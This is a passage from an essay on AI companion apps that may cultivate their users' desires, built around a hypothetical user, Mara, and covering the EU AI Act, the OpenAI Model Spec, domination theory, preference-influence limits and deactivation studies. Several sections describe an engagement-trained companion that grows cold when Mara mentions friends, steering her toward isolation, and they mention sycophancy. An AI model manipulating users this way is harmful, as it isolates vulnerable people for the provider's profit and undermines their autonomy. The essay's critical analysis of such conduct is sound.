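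Now suppose the baseline is what Mara would have wanted without the app, and that she would have stopped missing her friends after a week anyway, so that the difference fell to −2. That is 5 points from both where she started and where steering would take her. Both plans now receive a penalty of 0.3 × 5 × 9 = 13.5, and steering scores higher, 70.5 to 46.5. The penalty has no effect on which plan scores higher, because keeping up Mara's interest in her friends counts as interference just as much as reducing it.

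An example from Carroll and colleagues shows that there may be no neutral baseline. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a takeaway. The assistant should refuse if the baseline is what she wanted at first, but order the food if the baseline is what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues describe the choice between a person's preferences at different times as normative, and it is still normative when an engineer makes it by setting θₜ*.

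Measuring the distance raises the same problem, because a simple measure could penalise a good language tutor as heavily as Mara's app. The engineers could count some changes in desire as worse than others, but they would first have to decide which desires are worth having.

Judging the influence still keeps some of its advantage. The engineers make this judgement once, for everybody, before they have met any user, and they could publish it. That insults Mara less than an app that decides in the middle of a conversation that she doesn't mean what she says. But the penalty still depends on a view about what people should want.

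### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists practices that are illegal outright, and it starts with manipulation. Its first ban, in paragraph 1(a), applies if four conditions hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
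3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

Paragraph 1(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the system must again materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

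The first condition is hard to apply to an app whose behaviour came from training, because "purposefully" suggests that somebody meant to manipulate. An unintended effect is enough to meet the second condition. A company could argue that no one chose the cool tone, and a regulator could answer that the company chose to train on whatever kept people online. The third condition depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no one can know in Mara's case. But the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of groups, so a randomised comparison could supply some of the evidence.

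The fourth condition matters most for Mara. If she now sees nobody and has cancelled her sister's visits, a regulator could reasonably argue that the harm is significant. If she has dinner with friends every Saturday and has only missed out on a choir, the company has probably broken neither ban, even if it steered her deliberately and secretly. A harm requirement is one way to spare the friend with the wine, and without it the law might cover every advertisement with a catchy tune. But it means influence alone doesn't decide a case under Article 5. The threshold problem remains, because somebody has to decide how bad a life must get before the harm is significant.

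Paragraph 1(b) also classifies people by the kind of circumstances that critics such as Khader don't want held against them. The housebound user with an AI friend might dislike learning that the law treats her disability as a vulnerability, but the clause restricts what companies may do to her without limiting her own choices.

A newer proposal deals with companions directly, but only for children. *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI* (Zarkos, 2026) describes Article 14 of the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act. It would cover companions and general chatbots that minors can use, and would target system behaviour likely to create emotional dependency. All but very small providers would have to test products before release and monitor them afterwards. By default, with some exceptions, providers could not reuse what a child had said in earlier conversations.

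Zarkos compared the article with seven ways in which chatbots affect relationships. He found that it directly addresses four, including emotional dependency and compulsive use, but only partly addresses the displacement of human relationships, which matters most in Mara's case. It doesn't regulate trust or emotional closeness as such, and Zarkos approves, because he thinks protection becomes paternalistic once it treats every attachment as harm. He compared the text of the law with a list of risks, so his results don't show whether the safeguards would work, and the safeguards wouldn't protect an adult like Mara in any case.

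### OpenAI's rule about human agency

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values behind the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI adds that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

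The new Spec takes a position on premise 3 of the dilemma. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may consider how a user would react to new information or more time to think, and it may raise this with her, for example before she sends an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. This rules out one troubling reading of Anthropic's standard for Claude, on which Claude could decide by itself what Mara would endorse on reflection.

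The passage protects Mara better from an AI that wrongly discounts her desires than from one that wrongly certifies them as her own. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and a new subsection explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to judge what someone prefers. If Mara's companion ran on such a model, six months of memories would show that she likes to stay in. But the model took part in all the conversations behind those memories, so by using them faithfully, it could end up serving a desire it had cultivated.

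Valuing human agency supports the opposite conclusion, since it is hard to see how cooling towards Mara whenever she mentions a friend could strengthen her ability to choose. A model that had valued her agency from the start would not have given her that reason to stay in. Once the memories exist, though, the model has to decide how far to trust them. That decision is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples teach a model little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once.

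### Who controls the companion

A company can change the rules it writes for itself, so some philosophers care less about what a provider does to its users than about what it is able to do. In republican political theory, one person dominates another if he can interfere with her whenever he likes, even if he never does, as a kind master still dominates his slave. By this standard, nobody has to prove that the app steered Mara to show that the company dominates her. It is enough that the company could start steering her at any time and that she could do nothing about it.

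Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, applies this thinking to personalised AI advisors and makes three demands. Preventing domination must come before helping users fulfil their aspirations, the public must be able to contest the norms an advisor follows, and designers must recognise that some civic burdens can't be turned into personal projects. The third demand fits Mara's case, because an advisor that helped her become more content at home would be treating a lack of paid carers as a matter of self-improvement.

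In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Queloz replies to Lang (2025), who had proposed an AI advisor that reasons with its user about her values. Queloz doubts that the two sides would be equal, because in a dispute about what she wants, the AI could cite 132 earlier occasions when she felt differently. Lang answers him in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025). Lang thinks strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and compares the AI's records to the testimony of 30 close friends and relatives, or to an old diary.

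The comparison is weak in a case like Mara's. Thirty friends have watched her in thirty different settings, while the app's evidence would be 132 evenings of her talking to the app. If its tone affected what she said, all 132 records could be skewed in the same way. Lang would keep outsiders from steering an advisor by limiting its input to what its user tells it, but he admits that checking whether a company had complied would be tricky. He also accepts that non-domination comes first and that the public should be able to contest an advisor's norms, though he has reservations about how much democratic control Queloz wants.

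According to Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the trust and commitment that people expect of their friends presuppose three things: each friend's contributions come from that friend, no outsider can alter at will how either of them behaves, and no outsider can replace either of them while the friendship continues. A companion app meets none of these conditions. Lange contrasts it with a nanny, whose employers can set her hours, ask her to be stricter about bedtime and dismiss her, but can't rewrite her temperament. A provider can rewrite a companion's temperament overnight, and if Mara then complains to the companion, she isn't talking to anyone who made the change.

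Lange compares this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls for the words that Cyrano feeds to Christian. Even if she knew this, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and she couldn't reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian. For the same reason, Lange doesn't think a provider can fix the problem by disclosing its power in the terms of service.

In his view, the provider does wrong when it keeps this power and also designs the companion to invite the trust that belongs to a personal relationship. The wrong doesn't depend on bad intentions or a harmful update, although strong enough opposing reasons could outweigh it. It also differs from domination. The maker of an office program could have just as much power over its product without wronging users in this way, because they don't expect commitment from the program.

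Lange draws several duties from this. A provider shouldn't let a companion say it will always be there unless the provider will honor that promise. Providers should also keep decisions about a companion's character separate from their commercial interests. To that end, he suggests independent review of updates, compulsory notice, and limits on making money from what users confide. If a provider can't guarantee continuity, it should offer users help with the transition, a copy of their history, and time to opt out of a new personality. Makers of general chatbots who can foresee that people will use these chatbots as companions must either steer users away from that or take on the same duties.

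By this argument, Mara's app wrongs her from the day she downloads it, which is earlier than on any account of manipulation. But having power over someone is different from manipulating her, and a product can involve one without the other. Lange notes that a companion running on Mara's own computer, under her control, wouldn't give anyone this power. It could still flatter her into staying at home every night, while a company with full control might never steer anybody. A regulator who cared about Mara would therefore have to look at both power and manipulation.

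The duty of continuity can also make it harder to stop manipulation. The six o'clock messages are part of the companion's character, so removing them is the kind of sudden change that Lange objects to, and Mara might use her period of grace to keep them. If OpenAI had given long notice before withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, users would have been flattered for longer. It seems better to exempt the manipulative pattern from the duty and leave the rest of the companion as it was.

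### Influence nobody chose, and desires that remain

Many definitions of manipulation require intention, unlike Lange's complaint, but an app can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Jones and Bergen describe two responses. Some researchers drop intention from the definition and look only at effects. Others define it by how the system behaves and how its developers trained it. On this view, a system counts as deceiving strategically if it deceives people when doing so is advantageous and stops when it isn't.

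Engineers could test the second idea by retraining Mara's app without any reward for keeping people online and checking whether it still responds coolly when she mentions a friend. If it doesn't, the reward explains the behavior, and whoever chose the reward is responsible for the result. A company might plead ignorance before the test, but it could hardly do so if it saw the result and kept the reward.

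A rule against manipulation offers little guidance on a companion that changes people just by being pleasant. The companion's patience may make Mara less interested in her friends even though nobody rewarded the companion for that, and it would be odd to call all friendliness manipulation.

A rule also has to take effect in time. In the ten-week example, the app steers Mara for one week and the company benefits for the next nine. A regulator who stops the steering in week two is too late, because the company no longer needs it. So banning the influence removes the reward for cultivating desires only if the company also loses what it gained.

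The company could lose what it gained from steering without anyone deciding which users it had manipulated. In a hypothetical trial, 40 of every 100 users are still paying after six months with the steering app, compared with 30 of every 100 with a version that doesn't steer. About 10 of every 40 subscriptions would then be due to the steering, so a regulator could take away a quarter of the app's subscription income. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether Mara was one of the ten, and no one would have to tell Mara that she was.

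After the app has stopped sending the messages that steered her and the company has paid its fine, Mara would still rather talk to the app than ring her friends. The rules about influence don't cover how the app should treat that wish. It could explain what its messages used to do and ask what she makes of the wish now, but it would then be addressing her desire as well as the influence on it.

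## Having the AI or someone else question the desire

A friend who noticed that Mara had stopped going out would probably ask her about it and then accept her answer. The friend would be neither obeying Mara nor overruling her. Khader's joint inquiry is a similar process between institutions and the people they serve. An AI that talks to Mara every evening could ask her far more often than an institution could, and compare her answers with what she said months ago.

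### Old values or new ones

Lang wants AI advisors to help people live by their own values, rather than by a creed a designer built in, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. But people's values change, so an advisor has to decide which ones to follow. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "chase the horizon", adjusting to whatever its user values now, or "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with.

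Suppose Mara said on her first day that her friends came first, and now says that quiet evenings matter more. An advisor that follows her current values will help her stay in, even if the app taught her to want that. One that holds to her original values will keep sending her out, even if looking after a parent has genuinely changed what she cares about. Carroll and colleagues formalize the same choice as one between real-time and initial rewards. Lang rejects both as general policies. People do change their values, which is why the law lets them rewrite wills and divorce. But they also abandon values for bad reasons, as when someone finds vegetarianism hard and decides that she never believed in it.

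### Co-reasoning

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and its user work out together whether her values have changed. It would go roughly like this:

1. The advisor asks the user about her values and history, and perhaps also collects data such as her purchases. Lang favours using both, because people can misjudge themselves and behaviour is hard to interpret.
2. It builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she would like to be.
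3. When she asks for advice, it suggests whatever it predicts will bring her closer to the person she would like to be.
4. If she says that the advice doesn't reflect her values, it considers three explanations. Its models may have been wrong, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the old value without admitting it.
5. It asks about her reasons and feelings, and has to explain its own doubts when she asks. The more sudden, large and unexplained the change, the more explanation it expects.
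6. It revises its models if the explanation holds up, and leaves them alone if the evidence is unclear.

If Mara says she never cared much about seeing people, the advisor probably misunderstood her at the start, but if she says she no longer cares, her values may have changed. Lang would also consider how she feels. Feeling that she is betraying herself suggests she still holds the old value, while feeling that the old value belongs to someone else suggests a real change. He recognizes that such feelings can mislead. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but his guilt is no reason to stop.

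Lang's advisor can decline to update its picture of Mara until she explains the change, but it can't forbid anything. She has to show only that her values have changed, not that the new ones are good. That is less insulting than making her defend her evenings at home. It is still harder on people who explain themselves badly, and Lang leaves it to later work to design advisors for users with little self-insight.

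Slow changes are a bigger problem for Mara. Lang's advisor asks for more explanation when a change is abrupt, but six months of gentle steering might never produce an abrupt change. An advisor that updated its models a little every week could end up with an entirely new picture of her without asking her anything. It would need to compare what she says now with her earliest answers as well as with last month's. Lang's advisor also supports by default the outlook a user endorses after deliberation. By the sixth month, Mara's considered view is that she used to exhaust herself keeping up with everyone, so the advisor would start out in favor of her staying in.

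### A question and a push

Suppose the app no longer steers Mara, and her friend Priya has invited her to dinner. Mara writes that she would rather stay in.

"When we started, you said you wanted to see Priya every month," the app replies. "You haven't mentioned seeing her since April. Did I misunderstand, has that changed, or is something making it hard to go?"

Mara answers that she can't leave her parent alone after dark.

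"Would it help to find someone to sit with them, or to invite Priya to yours?" the app asks. "If you'd just like a quiet night, that's fine too."

The app could instead have asked, "Don't you think Priya will give up on you if you cancel again?" or, pushing the other way, "You sound worn out. Wouldn't a night in with me be nicer?" Both questions use Mara's guilt or tiredness to push her toward the one comfortable answer. In its original question, the app tells her what the question is based on, so she can correct it, and she can give any of several answers without disappointing anyone. But even that question would become a push if the app repeated it every evening until she agreed to go.

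Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, draws a similar contrast between nudging and Socratic questioning. A nudge changes what people do without changing their options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus worries that large-scale nudging by AI systems would undermine people's autonomy, and would prefer AI to ask open questions that help people reach their own judgements.

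The wording of a question can be a nudge. People sometimes choose differently when asked which option to reject instead of which to accept, so "Do you want to go?" and "Do you want to turn Priya down?" might get different answers. Koralus adds that strong, consistent effects of this kind are hard to find, and cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence for nudging after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. The wording of any one question may therefore matter less than which choices the app questions over six months. If it asked Mara to explain why she wanted to cancel her subscription but never why she had cancelled dinner, each question could be fair and the overall effect would still be to push her toward keeping the subscription. An auditor could check for this by counting the choices the app questions and how many of those make the company money.

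### When the questioner is also the suspect

If the app taught Mara to see her friends as draining, she will use that idea when the app asks why she stays in. Lang discusses a version of this worry as the Interference Problem. People tend to give machines too much authority, so a user may accept a false description of herself and then change to fit it. He expects the risk to be greatest for people who consult an advisor constantly, are easily influenced and have few other people around them. Mara fits this profile fairly well.

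Lang suggests that advisors should by default stick to formal text and factual claims in neutral wording. A companion app could hardly do that and still be a companion, so it is a poor choice for questioning a user's desire. Lang would also let users choose a more influential style, but those who choose a warm one may be the most at risk from it.

Queloz's worry about whoever controls the advisor is harder to answer. Lang replies that once an advisor is paired with its user, outsiders could steer it only through its built-in assumptions, such as its theory of how values change, and that the user would keep exchanging ideas with everyone else she knows. He suggests that companies might disclose those assumptions, perhaps by naming the philosopher whose theory the advisor uses on the product's label.

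This would stop a company from sending the advisor new instructions about Mara. But if training had already taught the advisor to keep people online, the company wouldn't need to send any. Mara also currently exchanges few ideas with other people, so she lacks the protection Lang expects her to have. The theory of how values change is a large exception, because it determines whether the advisor treats Mara's new contentment as growth or as an excuse. A company could choose a theory that led the advisor to treat such contentment as growth nearly every time, and most customers wouldn't understand from the label how that would affect them.

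The app's questions can still be useful. If Mara can't go out because nobody can sit with her parent, that is true no matter who asks her. But her answers can't show that the app didn't influence her.

### Limiting influence by measuring it

One could also measure how far an AI system moves people, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change in herself. In *Constructive Alignment*, which they presented in January 2026, Kanwal and Tran propose treating influence on people's preferences as something to keep within limits. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and suggest five constraints on an AI system:

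- It should not set these layers against one another, for example by feeding a nightly craving that conflicts with Mara's commitment to her friends.
- The person should approve of what happened when she looks back from the end.
- Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would otherwise have been.
- The factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

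The third constraint, which they call bounded influence, compares a system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ covers only the person's preferences, E is the expected value under each policy, and d is again a distance. Δ(t) must never exceed a cap, δ_max, and its sum over the whole period must not exceed a budget, B.

In the ten-week example, steering Mara for one week left her 10 points from her first desires for the other nine. If her desires would otherwise have stayed the same, that uses 10 × 9 = 90 points of the budget. If the app instead moves her one point further each week, so that she is 1 point away in the first week and 10 in the last, it uses only 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. A budget of 60 would therefore allow the gradual change but not the sudden one, although Mara ends up equally far from where she began. A cap of 5 would forbid both. The cap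 restricts slow drift as well because Kanwal and Tran's formula limits distance, although they present it as a limit on speed. A cap is also stricter than a penalty in the training score, because a system can't make up for breaking it by satisfying Mara more.

The requirement that Mara approve at the end is much weaker. Kanwal and Tran judge this by her final preferences, so an app that had made her content to stay in would pass. They note that the result depends on when she is asked, and mention checking over a longer period instead. The rule about beliefs protects her better. If the app has encouraged her to think that her friends find her dull, and they don't, it has broken the rule whether or not her evenings at home are good for her.

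Kanwal and Tran sketch their proposal without testing it or giving values for the limits. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction or discrimination, where people's existing preferences may already reflect harm. The system would also have to infer preferences from conversations it had taken part in, and Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences helps shape those preferences. Outside researchers could avoid this problem by comparing users of different versions of the system, but someone would still have to ask the users whose preferences had changed the most whether they welcomed the change.

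### People and tools outside the app

Mara's sister remembers what Mara was like before the app, and the app hasn't shaped the sister's opinions. She could remind Mara that she used to come home from dinners in a good mood, which contradicts the story that friends always drained her. But the sister wants Mara to visit again, and she sees little of Mara's evenings at home. Friends whom Mara has let down may be too hurt to judge fairly. Still, the sister and friends have different interests from the company's, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the app.

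Users can notice patterns together that none of them could see alone. If ten people compare their messages and find that all their companions become colder when they mention a friend, Mara has a reason to suspect the product rather than her own mood. But devoted users could also talk one another out of such suspicions, so she should trust the messages they share more than their enthusiasm.

Mara could also ask a different AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) advises researchers to put the same question to a personalised account and a temporary one, and to keep the AI that criticises an argument from seeing the reasoning of the AI that developed it. Mara could describe Priya's invitation to a chatbot with no memory of her. If it encouraged her to go and her companion didn't, she would learn that six months of shared history made a difference, but not which advice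 was better. If the two agreed, they might share a bias from similar training, such as sycophancy.

A counsellor or software adviser that Mara pays for separately would at least earn nothing from her subscription to the app. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes AI tools that could help people make decisions they would endorse. One is a recommender system trained on users' long-term endorsement and considered values instead of short-term engagement. To help Mara, such a tool would need some record of what she valued before she started using the app, or people who could tell it.

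### What happens when people stop

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment on taking a break from a digital product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, they randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised, and reported greater wellbeing.

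After the break, participants used Facebook much less and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If so, the amount people would pay to keep a product partly reflects their current use of it. The experiment dates from 2018, when Facebook was a way to follow other people and did not converse with its users as an AI does.

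Zhao, Wang and colleagues have since run a similar experiment with chatbots, described in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. They also reported more in-person contact and worked about as much as before. Their mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

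Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they usually got from AI, such as recipes. So a chatbot can apparently replace human contact even when people don't use it for company. The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), but the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this.

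Two weeks after the break, the two-week group was still less lonely and reported using ChatGPT less than the one-day group, but the difference in use was not significant among those who shared their usage records. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much people valued ChatGPT later, so their experiment can't show whether the Facebook result holds for chatbots. They also included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out the most attached users.

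The evidence is weaker for companion users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) draws on a survey of chatbot users. Of the 439 people who answered its second round, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing, apparently through less in-person contact, whether or not the analysis included those who had stopped. But no one was assigned to stop, and some people may give up a companion because their lives have improved, so comparing those who stopped with those who continued wouldn't show the effect of stopping.

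### If the desire weakens after a break

Suppose Mara takes a month off and then wants the app much less. The desire may still have been her own, because many desires need regular practice to stay strong. Someone who doesn't run all winter may want to run less by spring, even though running was her own pursuit. If Mara had been opening the app after dinner much as other people turn on the television, the break may have ended a habit she hardly cared about. She could give it up without deciding whether it had been authentic.

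The desire may also weaken because something during the break met the need behind it. If Mara's sister stays for the month and they eat together every night, Mara may no longer want the app because she is no longer lonely. Hunger also goes away after a meal, and that doesn't mean it wasn't the person's own. In this case, Mara's wish for company was her own all along, and the app was one way of satisfying it.

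A break can also distort a desire. Mara might decide that the app was never much good because she can no longer use it, as the fox did with the grapes. This could explain some of the fall in how much people valued Facebook. Elster's own test counts somewhat against that explanation, because a preference that had only adapted to losing an option should reverse once the option returns. Facebook's users could go back when the experiment ended, but they kept using it much less. That doesn't show whether they had learned something about Facebook or just lost the habit.

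An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could offer companion users a month off and randomly give half of them regular company or help at home. If the desire faded only in that half, loneliness had probably been sustaining it. Afterwards, they could randomly give everyone either the original app or a version that didn't steer them. If the desire returned more strongly with the original, steering had probably helped sustain it. Whatever the results, Mara would still have to decide what her own month showed. She might find that she had missed the app but preferred her sister's company, and use the app only on nights when her sister couldn't come.

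## Letting people act on a desire without treating it as proof of what is good for them

Mara will probably open the app tonight, whether or not anyone has worked out why she wants to. A trial or a month's break might eventually tell the company something about her desire, but it has to answer her message within seconds. The dilemma makes that answer look like a verdict on the desire. But "deferring to Mara" runs together four decisions, which the company could make separately:

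1. May Mara act on her desire?
2. Should the app help her do so?
3. Does the desire show what is good for her?
4. Should the company use her approval to train the app?

Librarians often treat whether a reader may borrow a book and whether it is good for him as separate questions. If he asks for a book of miracle diets, the librarian will fetch it, but she needn't believe that it is good for him. Even if he keeps renewing the loan, the library needn't buy more books like it.

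In the same way, Mara may spend her evenings with the app, and it should usually help her. But her wanting those evenings doesn't automatically show that they are good for her, and the company shouldn't automatically train on her approval. It would then go along with her desire without certifying it, which premise 2 of the dilemma rules out.

### Choosing and benefiting

People often choose things for reasons other than their own benefit. Mara moved to a new city to look after her parent, and as a result she sleeps less and has less company. A friend could support that decision without claiming it was good for her. Mara might even be insulted if someone suggested she did it for herself.

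In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen considered people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and held that neither can be reduced to the other. Keleher (2014) explains in *Sen and Nussbaum* that a person succeeds as an agent when she achieves her considered goals, whatever they are. Keleher's examples include being well nourished, protecting the environment and the demise of one's enemies. Achieving such goals may leave a person better or worse off.

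Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, also criticised economists who infer people's well-being from their choices. He thought they confuse choosing with benefiting "by what looks like a definitional trick", since someone may act for the sake of national pride, a football team or a great-aunt. Sen accepted that a desire can be evidence of what a person values. He noted that disappointment can make people worse off whatever they were hoping for, so refusing Mara could leave her worse off even if her evenings with the app did her no good.

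Sen's point applies to everyone, including people whom nobody has manipulated, so the company can decline to treat Mara's desire as proof of what is good for her without finding a fault in it. But the distinction doesn't explain why she may act on the desire. On Keleher's account, a goal counts towards someone's agency only if she chose it autonomously, and nobody knows whether Mara did.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, offers a better reason. In Groll's example, Bob, a competent patient who has had a stroke, refuses a feeding tube that he needs to survive. His doctor may try to persuade him, but she should respect his refusal even if she thinks the tube would be good for him. Groll distinguishes two ways Bob's will could decide the matter. It is "substantially decisive" if the doctor weighs it against everything else and it tips the balance. It is "structurally decisive"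 if it settles the question without any weighing. A doctor who only weighs a competent patient's will can disrespect him even when she does what he wants.

An app that weighed Mara's wish against the risk to her every evening would make the same mistake, even if it always let her in. How she spends her evenings is up to her, but her desire is only one piece of evidence about what is good for her. Bob's case doesn't fully support Mara's request, though, because he only wants his doctor to leave him alone, while she wants the app to do something for her.

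Khader also separates these matters in *Must Theorizing About Adaptive Preferences Deny Women's Agency?* (2012), where she argues that it need not. She defines adaptive preferences by their effect on welfare and their link to oppression, so an outsider can suspect that a preference is bad for a woman and still see her as acting for her own reasons. An abstract for *The 12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020) quotes her on the risk of criticising "legitimate but unfamiliar conceptions of the good". An outsider who keeps the two judgements separate can be wrong about what is good for Mara and still leave the decision to her.

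### How much help she can ask for

Being free to do something doesn't entitle a person to help with it. *Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) argued that we seem to judge the urgency of people's claims by objective standards, not by how much they want something. Scanlon imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, and says the man's claim on strangers for help with the monument isn't as strong as a claim for help getting enough to eat. Bruenig (2013) quotes and rejects this passage in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*. Scanlon himself admitted that the reasons for using objective standards seemed inconclusive and possibly circular.

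Mara's case differs because she pays for the app rather than asking strangers for aid, but the comparison still suggests that the company owes her some kinds of help more than others. Listening to her after a bad night with her parent meets a serious need. If she asked for a companion that got jealous when she went out, because it would feel more real, the company could refuse, however badly she wanted it.

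It also matters why the app helps her. Sen calls a person's freedom "effective" when other people exercise control as she would choose, and do so because she would choose it. Keleher gives the example of citizens who want peace abroad. A politician increases their effective freedom if she works for peace because they want it, but not if she does so only to protect her investment in an oil company.

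An auditor can test what an app's behaviour depends on by asking it to help her spend more time with it, and then asking it to help her cancel her subscription. If it helps quickly and fully with the first request but slowly with the second, its help depends on what earns the company money.

### Preferences as information

AI developers commonly assume that an AI system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy her preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this part of a "preferentist" approach and argues against it. In the paper's view, people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. Mara might want to stay in tonight because she is tired or because she values calm, and those reasons call for different kinds of help.

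Preferences also change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings is no better informed than the one it replaced. So aiming to satisfy Mara's preferences doesn't settle which ones to satisfy.

They also think developers misdescribe their own training data. The people who compare a chatbot's answers for a developer usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it would improve their own lives. A dog show judge can likewise give a poodle first prize without wanting to own one. On this view, the training target was a standard for good answers rather than anyone's preferences, and the ratings were information about that standard.

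The description fits paid raters better than it fits Mara. When she clicks thumbs up at midnight, she may just mean that she enjoyed herself. Her approval is therefore a poorer guide to the standard than a rater's judgement, which gives the company a reason to treat the two differently.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning general-purpose assistants with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them. It still has to learn what each user prefers, but that is separate from learning how to help. So Mara's taste for quiet evenings could shape tonight's conversation without changing what counts as a good companion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review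 and don't claim to argue decisively for any one thesis.

### What the company would do differently

When Mara writes at eight o'clock, the app would talk to her. She wouldn't have to explain herself or pass a test first.

The company would stop rewarding the app for ratings that come from long emotional use. Such ratings are a doubtful guide, since Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. The rule could cover everyone who has had frequent personal conversations with the app for more than a few weeks, so nobody would need to decide which users it had manipulated. Mara could still report that the app had mixed up her parent's medication times, and engineers could check the error.

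Counting these ratings for less wouldn't be enough. In the ten-week example, steering Mara scores 3 in the first week and 9 in each later week, while supporting her friendships scores 6 every week. Suppose the developers multiply every rating after the first week by w. Over n weeks, the totals are:

Steering: 3 + 9w(n − 1)

Supporting her friendships: 6 + 6w(n − 1)

Steering scores higher whenever w is greater than 1/(n − 1). To prevent this, the developers would have to count each later rating for less than a ninth of its value over ten weeks, and less than a twenty-fifth over 26 weeks. Halving the later ratings would still leave steering ahead, by 43.5 to 33 over ten weeks. Leaving the later ratings out is simpler than finding a low enough weight for them.

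Early ratings have problems too, because people rate flattering answers highly even after a single conversation. The company could also undo the change outside training, by testing two versions of the app and keeping the one with more renewals. That would still reward the app for Mara's attachment, even if none of her ratings reached the training data.

The last change is to keep the alternatives visible and easy to reach. If Priya has invited Mara to dinner, Mara should be able to reply as easily as she can open a chat. She should also be able to pause the app, cancel it or take her history elsewhere without the companion pleading with her to stay. Offering her a long menu of activities every evening would be a mistake, because a few options she has said she cares about would help her more. Keleher illustrates Sen's view of trivial options with the post, since nobody would be freer for having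 to choose the van and airport for each letter.

### A quieter form of disrespect

Mara might find this condescending, because the company gives her what she asks for, as one might humour a child, and then ignores her opinion of it. In Terlazzo's terms, the company respects Mara's freedom to live by her own convictions but may not treat her as an authority on her own good.

The best reply is that the company has disqualified itself from relying on Mara's approval, because it has spent six months influencing her and earns money when she approves. This doesn't imply that she is stupid, just as a judge wouldn't imply that a juror was stupid by dismissing him because the defendant had been taking him out to dinner. The company should tell Mara why it is discounting her approval. If it collected her ratings and secretly threw them away, she would have good reason to feel insulted.

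The comparison with a juror has a limit. A court can find another juror, but nobody can replace Mara as a witness to her own life, so what she says about the app still has to count for something. If she says that she sleeps better after talking to it, that gives the company better evidence of her well-being than a thumbs up does. This objection is a good reason not to dismiss her desire as evidence altogether, but the proposal only says that the desire isn't proof.

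### Helping strengthens the desire

The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that each evening Mara spends with the app may make her want the next one more. So the company can't meet her requests and claim that it hasn't influenced her desire.

Refusing her could also change her desire, because she might adapt to losing the app. The company should therefore look for the form of help that meets her request while strengthening the desire least. For example, the companion could answer when she writes but never write first, and it could be less effusive. The friendly versions in the trial had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health, so Mara might lose little from a plainer manner except some enjoyment at the start.

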